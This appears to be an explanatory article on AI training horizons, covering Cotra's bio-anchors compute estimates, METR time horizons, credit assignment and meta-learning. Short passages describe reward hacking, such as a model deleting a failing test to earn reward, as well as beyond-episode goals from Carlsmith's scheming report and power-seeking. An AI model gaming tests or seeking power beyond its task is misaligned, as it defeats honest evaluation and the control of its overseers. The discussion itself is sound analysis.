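# Training on short and long tasks: how AI systems gain long-horizon abilities, and when they might seek power

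## Training episodes, task length and the four things called a horizon

In machine learning, *horizon* loosely means how far ahead in time something reaches. It can refer to the length of a task, the delay before a learner gets feedback, or how far in the future the outcomes that a system aims for are. The subject draws attention because developers train AI systems mostly on tasks that give feedback within seconds, minutes or hours, while work such as developing a drug or building up a company takes years.

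The difference matters for when *transformative AI* might arrive, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report on how much computation training such a system would take, puts this effect at roughly a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. The difference also matters for safety, because a system that pursues aims over years may have more use for money and influence than one whose task ends in ten minutes.

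### From a bug to a company

A software firm might want a language model to fix a bug, then build a whole product, then run a company for a year.

Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer feeds the model a very large collection of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. After enough of this, the model can write code and predict fairly well what a bug report looks like and how programmers tend to answer one.

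Next comes *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In the bug example, the developer gives the model a program with a failing test and ten minutes to fix it. The model reads files, edits some of them, runs the program and stops. A script then runs the tests and returns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The model makes many attempts at the same bug, and the algorithm raises the probability of the actions in the successful ones.

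A reward based on how the task turned out is an *outcome reward*. It is easy to compute but rather crude. An attempt may contain two hundred actions, and a single number at the end does not show which of them mattered. Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*. A simple algorithm reinforces every action in a successful attempt equally, including the useless ones. This works because, over many attempts, the useful actions turn up more often among the successes. An outcome reward also doesn't depend on how the model got the result. If the model can earn the reward by deleting the failing test, training will encourage that too. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A developer who distrusts outcome rewards can instead use *process-based supervision*, in which an overseer reads the steps and rewards those that look good, regardless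 of how things later turn out.

A human team might need several weeks to build the product. The same procedure works in principle, but the reward arrives after many thousands of actions, each attempt costs far more, and automatic tests cover only part of what makes a product good. The developer might work up to this task through a *curriculum*, which orders training tasks from easier or shorter to harder or longer.

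The procedure barely works for the company. The year's profit depends on a hire in February, a price change in June, and a good deal of luck, and it takes a year to measure. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives founding a company as an example of a task that an AI in a data centre cannot practise a billion times a day. One hope is *meta-learning*, which means training a model to be good at learning new skills by itself. Such a model could learn to run a company on the job, as a new manager does.

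### Where an episode ends

An *episode* is the stretch of activity whose consequences can affect the reward for a given action, and so how training adjusts the model. In the bug-fixing case, it lasts ten minutes. If the patch crashes a customer's server three weeks later, the crash doesn't affect the training. The *training horizon* is the length of the episodes a developer trains the model on.

Developers also use "episode" for any natural-seeming unit at the end of which they give a reward, such as one conversation with a user. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the longer report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls that unit the intuitive episode and contrasts it with the incentivized episode, the span over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The definition in the previous paragraph follows the incentivized sense. An episode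 in this sense cannot be longer than the training run. If training runs from January to July, no episode can exceed six months, because no adjustment to the model could have depended on anything later.

A small experiment by Krueger and colleagues, which Carlsmith describes, shows how the two senses can differ. Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. A standard method, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed, taught the agent to take the point. Another method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward has followed each action. With some settings it taught the agent to give almost 90% of the time, even though the designers had set the algorithm to ignore later days. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent that usually gives has usually just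 received 10 points from the day before, so the algorithm's estimate for giving becomes high. A developer who assumed that the agent would never learn to look beyond the current day, because each day was called an episode, would have been wrong.

Carlsmith concedes that the concept is hard to define precisely. One reader replied that it is confused, and that he should weaken some of his report's conclusions about long-term goals from "this can't happen, by definition" to "I expect this to be rare". The weaker claim is enough for most purposes here.

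### Four quantities, one word

Of the four quantities called a horizon, only the training horizon describes how a developer set up the training.

Cotra's *effective horizon length* is a property of the learning problem. For the bug-fixing model, it is how much experience the model must process, on average, before one can tell with reasonable confidence whether a small change to its internal numbers helped or hurt. Cotra measures it in subjective seconds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a guide to Cotra's report, defines one subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second, or about three or four words for a language model.

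Cotra's effective horizon length can differ from the length of an episode. In Cotra's example of a model that answers customer service calls, it is probably much shorter. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and a mistake there shows up almost at once. The right reply also tends to depend more on the last thing the customer said than on how the call will end. Luck can make the horizon longer than the episode. A company's profit swings so much for outside reasons that one year's results might be very weak evidence that a manager is slightly better, and it could take many company-years to detect the difference. Cotra thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible for a transformative system, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate, since the compute needed for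 training grows with the horizon.

The *time horizon* describes what a finished model can do. It measures how long the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, take people. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and their colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR uses mainly software tasks, and a model's time horizon on other kinds of work can be very different.

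Lastly, the *goal horizon* is how far into the future a system's own goals extend. Saying that a model has a goal means that it picks actions because of the outcomes it expects, and would choose differently if its expectations changed. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns outcomes later than any that training could reward or punish. A *reward-seeker* is a model that aims at reward within the current episode, so its goal horizon ends when the episode does.

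The table applies all four to the bug-fixing model. The figures are invented.

| Quantity | What it describes | For the bug-fixing model |
|---|---|---|
| Training horizon | The training set-up | Ten minutes |
| Effective horizon length | The learning problem | Anything from seconds to many attempts, depending on how noisy the reward is |
| Time horizon | The trained model's ability | Ten human hours |
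| Goal horizon | The trained model's aims | Unknown from its scores: perhaps until the tests pass, perhaps indefinite |

The definitions allow the combination in the table, a training horizon of ten minutes and a time horizon of ten hours. Building a product consists largely of small pieces of work. A model that can fix one fault, write down what remains and start on the next might finish the product by completing enough ten-minute pieces in sequence. Whether real models can do this, and to what extent, is an empirical question.

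A model can also be able to complete long tasks without having long-term goals. One that reliably finishes a ten-hour job may have no goals concerning what happens after delivery. Conversely, a model trained on short tasks may develop long-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within a ten-minute window. It could learn the goal of having as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. Both goals might earn much the same reward, so the reward alone would not favour either. Carlsmith draws an analogy with human evolution, which has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, though some people still try to benefit the very distant future.

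### Human hours, tokens and the calendar

"A long task" is also ambiguous because its length can be measured by the hours a person would need, the number of tokens or actions the model produces, or the calendar time that passes.

METR's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, but readers often mistake it for elapsed time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated measurements, states that the figure is not how long a model can work on its own. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite. A job that takes a person a week might take a model an hour. METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour mathematics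 problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because the work is not serial and a thousand people could do it side by side. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, though the equation seems harder. Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, answered that the measure deliberately sets expertise aside and is meant to capture something closer to the number of actions a task requires. He thought counting actions would be a reasonable alternative, but a "mushy" one. Equal multiples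 of human time also don't mean equal increases in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

For training, the other two clocks, tokens and calendar time, often matter more. Tokens largely determine the computing bill and how many actions the credit for a result must be divided among. Calendar time limits how many episodes fit into a training run. Cotra imagines a model that spends several subjective years on a theorem or a novel, in perhaps a few hours of real time, before a person judges the result. Running the company can't be compressed in this way, because even if a model drafts a year's worth of contracts in an afternoon,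 the customers will still take a year to decide whether to renew.

However, a task that takes a lot of calendar time can still give fast feedback. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, the programmer Dan Luu describes leaving an agent in a loop for a month to speed up a text-search program. The agent had speed tests to work against throughout, so it didn't have to wait a month to learn whether a change had helped.

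### Chess, a novel and a bomb

A game of chess seems like a clear example of an episode. It has a beginning and an end, and if a program is rewarded for winning, the reward for move 12 depends on what happens at move 40. A game that takes two people an afternoon may take a program playing itself a few seconds, so its length depends on whether it is measured in human time or computer time. The effective horizon can also be much shorter than the game. Cotra notes that OpenAI's system learned to play the video game Dota 2 well with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, although a match takes about 20, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole match. An episode can also span more than one game. Carlsmith describes a developer who trains a thousand agents for a hundred games each and keeps only the one that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice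 early games to prepare for the last, this selection favours doing so, and the episode then covers all hundred games, though the pressure may be weak.

Carlsmith warns against putting the training horizon of next-word prediction at a single token, even though a model reading a novel in pretraining is corrected after every token. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, what the model computes at one word remains available when it predicts later words. Training therefore favours computation that helps with later predictions, across as much of the book as the model takes in at once. A detail in chapter two may help it predict the name of the thief in chapter thirty. But the model's predictions never change the novel, so this kind of training rewards foreseeing events and not bringing them about. Predicting a novel is also an unclear measure of how long a task the model can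 do, because most of the hundred thousand predictions are tiny separate jobs and only a few need the whole book. Writing a good novel would be a long task in METR's sense, since every chapter limits what the next can do.

The bomb example is the hardest of the three. A user asks a chatbot to help build a bomb that will go off in several years. The model refuses, and a human rater rewards the refusal immediately. The harm is years away, but the training horizon is one short exchange, because the reward depended on the rater's *prediction* of an explosion, not on an actual explosion. Carlsmith considers such predictions and chooses not to count them. Under his definition, a consequence falls within the episode only if it happens before the training adjustment and then influences it. Short episodes can evidently teach behaviour that serves the distant future, but the refusal shows almost nothing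 about the model's goal horizon. The model may want approval in this conversation. It may want people not to die in any year, which is a beyond-episode goal that most people would welcome. Or it may follow a rule against helping with bombs without aiming at any outcome.

### What is in dispute

The debate comes down to three questions. Can training on short tasks produce ability at long ones? How could developers lengthen the tasks used in training, and what limits them? And does training on longer tasks make a system more likely to *seek power*, that is, to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom of action beyond what the assigned task permits?

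An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. If ten-minute episodes turn out to be enough to produce a model that can run a company, the expense of year-long episodes would do little to delay such models. They would not necessarily be safe, since the gold-coin model shows that a short training horizon does not limit the goal horizon. If short training is not enough, developers would have a strong motive to use longer episodes, but they would still need the money, graders and years to do so.

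Successfully lengthening episodes would not settle whether models will seek power, either. Carlsmith notes that a month-long episode still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month. A model that openly gave up reward within the month for the sake of later outcomes would get less reward, just as it would with five-minute episodes. Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, but admits to having trouble saying why. Even a model with such goals might not seek power. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival, but a model could have that reason and lack the ability or opportunity to act on it.

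## The cost of training directly on long tasks

In principle, a developer could train a model to run a company for a year by having it run companies for a year. Cotra's 2020 report contains the best-known attempt to estimate the cost of such training. Its central assumption is that the cost grows in proportion to the effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped. If judging a change takes two hours of experience instead of one, training requires about twice as much experience in total.

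### The formula

Cotra counts computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Cotra estimates the total for a training run as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- *F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second.
- *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds.
- *P* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
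- *K* and *α* are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the number of parameters.

K × P^α is the number of effective horizons the model has to go through in training. Multiplying this by H gives the seconds of experience, and multiplying that by F gives the computation. With α at 0.8, training a model with ten times the parameters takes about six times as many effective horizons. Computation is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as much computation.

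Cotra's worked example is a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. People take hours to get good at a new game, so H is one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. Cotra guesses that the model must be bigger than a bee's brain but may be smaller than a mouse's, and sets F at 1e11 (a 1 followed by eleven zeros) and P at 3e9. K is 1,700. The calculation then runs as follows:

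- P^α = (3e9)^0.8, or about 3.8e7.
- Multiplying by 1,700 gives about 6.5e10 effective horizons.
- At 3,600 seconds each, that is about 2.3e14 subjective seconds.
- At 1e11 FLOP per second, the total is about 2e25 FLOP.

At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the run would cost $200 million. (The printed version of this calculation has 1e11 in place of 3e9 as the number of parameters. That would give about 4e26 FLOP, so it seems to be a slip.)

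Most of the expense comes from the amount of play. The model would spend 65 billion hours on games, or more than seven million years, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 system trained on about 7,000 subjective years. If the games took a week to learn instead of an hour, training the same model would take 168 times as much compute, or about 4e27 FLOP, which would cost $39 billion at the same price per FLOP.

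### From half a minute to a year

For a transformative model, Cotra's central values are far larger. F is about 1e16, ten times the report's central estimate for the human brain, and P is about 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. Cotra was very unsure of H, so the report divides its possible values into three ranges and estimates the compute for each. Within each range, the report treats every order of magnitude as equally likely.

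| Case | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

The report gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, but that can't be right, because the median would then be about 65 days instead of the stated one year. A lower end of 1.7 weeks gives the stated median and makes all three ranges equally wide, as Cotra intended. The compute medians are also somewhat further apart than the formula implies. From the short case to the long case, the median horizon grows a millionfold, but the median compute grows ten-millionfold.

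Cotra took the long case seriously mainly because evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to tell which animals were better at learning new skills.

A long horizon makes the computation needed for training impractical only if the model also has many parameters. Cotra also considered a model that runs on as much computation as before but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. With a horizon of between 1 and 32 years, the median estimate for training it is about 3e33 FLOP, less than even in the medium case. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. Under the same assumption about parameters, the video-game learner would have cost only a few million dollars, yet nobody had built one by 2020 despite various attempts.

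### When a task mixes timescales

A single value of H is a simplification, because most training teaches skills with very different feedback times. A language model learns grammar from neighbouring words, but it has to learn from much longer stretches of text to keep a character consistent through a novel. H has to be some kind of average of these feedback times.

Cotra had heard several views on what the average horizon, H, would be. Some people expected long-horizon skills to add little to the compute needed for next-word prediction and similar short-horizon training. Others expected the longest skills to need a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1%. If that 1% had a horizon of one year, it would be enough to raise H to at least 3.7 days, even if all the other data gave feedback instantly.

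A mixture model covers the ground between these views. Take ten timescales, from 1 second, 10 seconds and 100 seconds up to 1e9 seconds, which is about 32 years. Put a fraction q of the data on the shortest. Put the same fraction of what remains on the next, and so on, with everything left over going to the last. The effective horizon is the average:

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

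With q = 0.8, 80% of the data has a one-second horizon, 16% a ten-second horizon, 3.2% a hundred-second horizon, and so on. Each step has a fifth as much data as the one before but ten times the length, so its contribution to the effective horizon H doubles, from 0.8 seconds to 1.6 to 3.2 and so on. The first nine timescales contribute 409 seconds in total and the last contributes 512, so H is about 15 minutes. With q = 0.2, about 13% of the data ends up at the 32-year timescale and H is about 4.4 years. H is just as sensitive to q at other values, with q = 0.5 giving 25 days and q = 0.9 giving 9 seconds.

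In the 15-minute mixture, only about one data point in two million has a 32-year horizon, yet those points make up more than half of the total experience. A forecaster would therefore need to know how much very rare, very long experience a model needs, and Cotra gives no estimate of q. Cotra began the investigation leaning towards the view that long-horizon training would dominate, and ended it "very uncertain". Differing intuitions on this point seemed to Cotra an important source of disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive.

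### Noise in the credit

Cotra's definition makes training compute proportional to H but doesn't explain why a longer task should have a larger H. One reason is credit assignment. Suppose a model takes 100 actions and gets a small reward after each, partly by luck. If the training algorithm can't match rewards to actions, it credits the first action with all 100 rewards, including the luck in each. If the luck is independent from step to step, the variance of that credit is about 100 times that of a single reward. The first action's real effect is no larger, so estimating it equally precisely takes about 100 times as many samples.

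Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked this out for a simple reinforcement learning algorithm and a task whose steps don't affect one another. Let h be the number of steps over which the algorithm pays attention to later rewards. The variance of the gradient, the adjustment that the algorithm computes for the model, is then approximately

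Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is noise inherent to the task and Π is noise from misplaced credit. When h is 1, the bracket is zero and only the task's own noise remains. For large h, the Π term grows almost in proportion to h. A larger batch can exactly cancel a larger variance, so the experience needed to reach a given level of skill should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

The researchers tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the model sees a random digit, guesses what it is, and gets an immediate reward of 1 or 0. A guess doesn't affect later digits, so crediting it with later rewards only adds noise. The researchers made the algorithm credit guesses with later rewards anyway, varying the horizon h from 1 to 256, and counted the guesses the model needed to reach 99% accuracy. The count closely followed a straight line in h. The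 fit was worse for short horizons and larger models, and at very short horizons the count even fell as h rose, which the researchers attributed to badly tuned training settings.

The fixed part of the training compute matters to Cotra's argument. If it equaled the compute for 100 steps of horizon (an invented figure), lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 would raise the total by about 9%, while going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would raise it about ninefold. Compute grows in proportion to the horizon only once misplaced credit is the main source of noise, and Hilton and colleagues were unsure whether realistic tasks ever reach that point. However, the digit task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard, because the model gets a reward at every step and never has to find a rare success before it can learn. Cotra's H is meant to include sparse and noisy rewards as well as delay, so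 the toy result sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on H.

The same study covered three games from a benchmark called Procgen and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Scores in such games rise unevenly with training, so the researchers measured each model by the least compute any model in its family needed to match its score. On this measure, performance followed a smooth power law in model size and amount of play. The best model size grew in proportion to the compute budget raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the game. Cotra's α of 0.8 implies a power of about 0.56, which is within that range, though Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exact exponents literally.

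The multiplier in front of the power law varied far more. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on digit recognition with h set to 1. Earlier work on next-token prediction had found only a twentyfold difference between small images and text. This supports Cotra's assumption that a single multiplier can differ enormously between tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the horizon causes the difference. Hilton and colleagues consider the horizon a plausible cause, but they varied it on its own only for the digits. Dota 2 differs from digit recognition in many other ways, including the type of network they used. They also suspect that the horizon can change during training, as a model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

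The researchers trained all their models from scratch. They roughly estimated that in Dota 2 even an infinitely wide network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person, but they expected a smaller gap for models with useful pretraining. Nearly all current language models have had that pretraining, so the study's results probably overstate how much practice they need.

### At most one bit

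Even when luck plays no part, a pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. It carries a full bit only when the model passes half the time. At a 90% success rate, a result carries about 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% about 0.08, because the model learns little from an outcome that was nearly certain. These amounts don't depend on the length of the attempt, so a week-long project graded only pass or fail gives at most one bit, the same as a ten-second sum.

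In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining. A language model's vocabulary has some 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so learning which one came next can supply up to about 16 bits of information for every token the model processes. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to around 3 bits well into pretraining, when it can predict most of the text.

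In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. An episode of 10,000 tokens yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 completed half the time, Ord guesses that the model produces a million output tokens, and so gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that the loss of information per hour of computing is between 1,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold. The loss grows as episodes lengthen. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model trained on month-long projects would get a single bit of feedback for each month of work.

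Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits. A model may fail to absorb most of the information in its pretraining data, and much of that information is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded, by contrast, is nearly always useful. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Even a few bits can help a lot if the model is already capable. About 13 bits are in principle enough to pick out the best of ten thousand sensible plans that a model already has, but they would be useless to a model that still had to learn English.

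So the one-bit limit is a much stronger argument against teaching a model everything through long episodes than against using them to adjust a model that already knows most of what it needs. Ord similarly explains the success of reinforcement learning by its ability to teach a narrow skill in great depth, though he expects it to add less breadth than pretraining did.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also found that returns to reinforcement learning diminish steeply. He used OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models to compare spending more compute on reinforcement learning with letting the finished model think for longer. To match the gain from 100 times more thinking, developers typically needed 10,000 times more training compute. Increases of that size were feasible at first because developers had started with very little compute for this training. The results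 don't isolate the effect of episode length, so they support a horizon penalty only indirectly.

### Measuring a horizon in practice

Even if the cost rises with the horizon, a forecaster needs to know the horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines whether forecasters can determine it. The hypothesis is that the compute needed to learn a task equals its horizon length times a power of the model's size, with the same exponent for every task. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years, so their horizon lengths could differ by up to eight orders of magnitude.

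The review tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't in practice be used to estimate the compute for transformative AI. One obstacle is that developers rarely train on a long task directly. They first pretrain on something else or build a curriculum, and then need only a little data from the long task. Applying the formula to the whole task would overstate the compute needed. The researcher suggests applying it to each phase of training separately, with its own horizon, but had not tested this.

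The other obstacle is that it is hard to measure how data needs grow with model size. The best evidence comes from fitting curves to many training runs, and strong teams have got this wrong. For language models, a later and more careful study differed noticeably from early measurements. It found that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1. At Cotra's central model size, raising α from 0.8 to 1 with K fixed would multiply the compute about 800-fold, nearly as much as moving from one of the three horizon cases to the next. In practice a forecaster would also refit K, which could cancel part of the change.

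In a discussion below the review, its author put the probability that α is 1 at more than 50%, and thought the horizon multiplier was harder to estimate. Only a handful of organisations could measure it by experiment, and only for existing training methods. The alternative is to estimate it from the length of a task's feedback loops, which probably gives too high a number. For example, someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback, such as a customer's reaction or a missed deadline, well within a month, and nobody knows how to break the job into such pieces and weigh them. The author advised keeping Cotra's broad range and perhaps leaning towards its short end, because researchers had so often turned long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems.

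This is a fair conclusion about forecasting, but it doesn't show that long-horizon training requires few resources. The review found the theoretical case weakly positive and the experiments inconclusive.

### The bill in 2026

Developers have not come close to using as much compute as Cotra's long case calls for. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reports Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train notable models, including both pretraining and later fine-tuning. In December 2026, the highest estimate was about 9.4e26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

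Some of the strongest models used much less compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP each. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the statement. backslashN adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply there points out that because McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

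Comparing directly with Cotra's medians is misleading because they assume 2020 algorithms, and better algorithms get more from each FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cites estimates based on Epoch AI's data that algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. After six years of tripling, one FLOP in 2026 does as much as about 730 did in 2020. The last column below applies this adjustment.

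| Case | Median, 2020 algorithms | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's compute | Same, after six years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1e31 FLOP | 11,000 | 15 |
| Medium | 3e34 FLOP | 32 million | 44,000 |
| Long | 1e38 FLOP | 110 billion | 150 million |

The adjustment is rough and assumes that training on long tasks has benefited as much as the rest of AI training. Even so, the short case, unlike the long one, now looks feasible within a few years. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

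Current AI abilities don't rule out the short case. Alexander argues that they do, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours. But he confuses METR's time horizon, which measures finished models, with Cotra's H, which is a property of the learning problem. A model that learned from feedback within seconds may still manage day-long jobs. Cotra's compute threshold for the short case also hasn't been reached yet.

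Alexander also holds that the choice between horizons matters little next to algorithmic progress. It does matter less than it seemed to in 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from more hardware and better algorithms combined. At that rate, developers would cross the ten-million-fold gap between the short and long medians in about seven years, compared with nearly thirteen at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra's forecast assumed.

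## Arguments that short-task training can or cannot produce long-task ability

By Cotra's central figures, developers can't afford to train a model directly on year-long tasks, so it matters a lot whether short tasks can teach the same abilities. The best-known argument that they can't, from Cotra's 2020 report, concerns the ability to learn something new. A chemist who joins a drug company takes several months to learn about its compounds and unpublished results. A model that ran the company's research would have to do the same, and Cotra suspected that only training on long tasks could teach it how.

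### The meta-learning argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A transformative model must learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.
2. Ordinary training is far less efficient than human learning and is unlikely to catch up soon.
3. The model must therefore acquire efficient learning as a skill of its own, through meta-learning.
4. Evolution produced efficient learners by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes, which lasted months or years. It may take about as long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

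If all four hold, the effective horizon for training a transformative model is months or years. Cotra offered this as a "naive" starting point and listed several ways it could be wrong.

**Whether the model must learn like a person.** Cotra saw two ways for a single model to speed up economic growth tenfold. It could replace people in a wide range of jobs, or it could do the hardest parts of research too fast for human scientists to keep up and help. In both cases, it would constantly encounter things its training data didn't cover.

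In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) largely gave up this premise, arguing that automating most of AI research might be enough because the resulting systems could then develop the efficient learners. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Cotra also thought AI research was unusually easy to automate with short-task training. One commenter was unconvinced, replying that trying many small changes to model designs and training algorithms would yield some progress, but that the easy gains might run out and that inventing a much more efficient learning algorithm looks as hard as other science. The premise is still plausible for a system that must master an unfamiliar field alone, but the first transformative systems may not have to do that.

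Ordinary training requires far more experience than human learning does. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

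The size of the gap depends on what counts as human training data. A commenter on the 2022 update estimated that a person takes in about 1e15 bits through the senses over three decades, but only about 1e10 bits of language. GPT-3's training text contains at most 6e12 bits, assuming no more than 20 bits per token. So people need far less language than GPT-3 did but may take in more data overall. But much of what people see is redundant, and Helen Keller mastered language without sight or hearing.

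Cotra rejected one apparent counterexample, a game-playing system called EfficientZero that needed only about two hours of play to learn each game. It spent most of that time learning facts that a person works out in under a minute, such as that the paddle moves left and right.

**Whether efficient learning has to be trained over long stretches.** Language models can already do *in-context learning*, which means learning from material in their *context window*, the text they can take in at once, without changing their parameters. In 2022 Cotra wanted to see a model learn to play an unfamiliar video game decently with a few hours of experience, and didn't count the examples then available as efficient learning. For instance, a model that translates an English sentence into French after seeing two such translations already knows both languages, and a bilingual person would see the pattern at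 once.

Models came close to this in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with first-time human players. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

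Much of the improvement came from better handling of memory. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on the public games with models released before Astra, without changing the models' parameters. Their software had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simpler change, keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. Astra scored only 62.7% when it had to rely on the notes it chose to carry forward. Models from outside the largest developers benefit too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) scored 75.56 with an open-weight model that learned each test game only through its context and its own files.

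These results are evidence against the claim that models can't learn new things efficiently, but they are weaker evidence about long horizons. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The scores also don't show how long the training episodes were. The results don't contradict Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train a model that learns new games, because Astra's estimated training compute is nearly 50 times as large.

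Learning that takes a person months is a harder case. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a language model trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to work through all this before producing its next token. It can write notes, but it has to read them with the same parameters as before. A student who spends weeks on the books changes her brain as she studies, so a month later she can partly understand a sentence that made no sense to her at first.

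One respondent agreed that current models would fail but disagreed that the obstacle is permanent. Once a model writes down a conclusion, the text is available to its earliest layers at the next step, so the number of layers doesn't limit the total length of its reasoning. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and to try a different explanation when one doesn't help. Byrnes replied that such notes are just a longer textbook. Nobody had run the experiment when they debated it. The ARC games don't settle the question, because their rules build on simple notions such as objects and movement, and a player doesn't have to master one new concept to understand the next.

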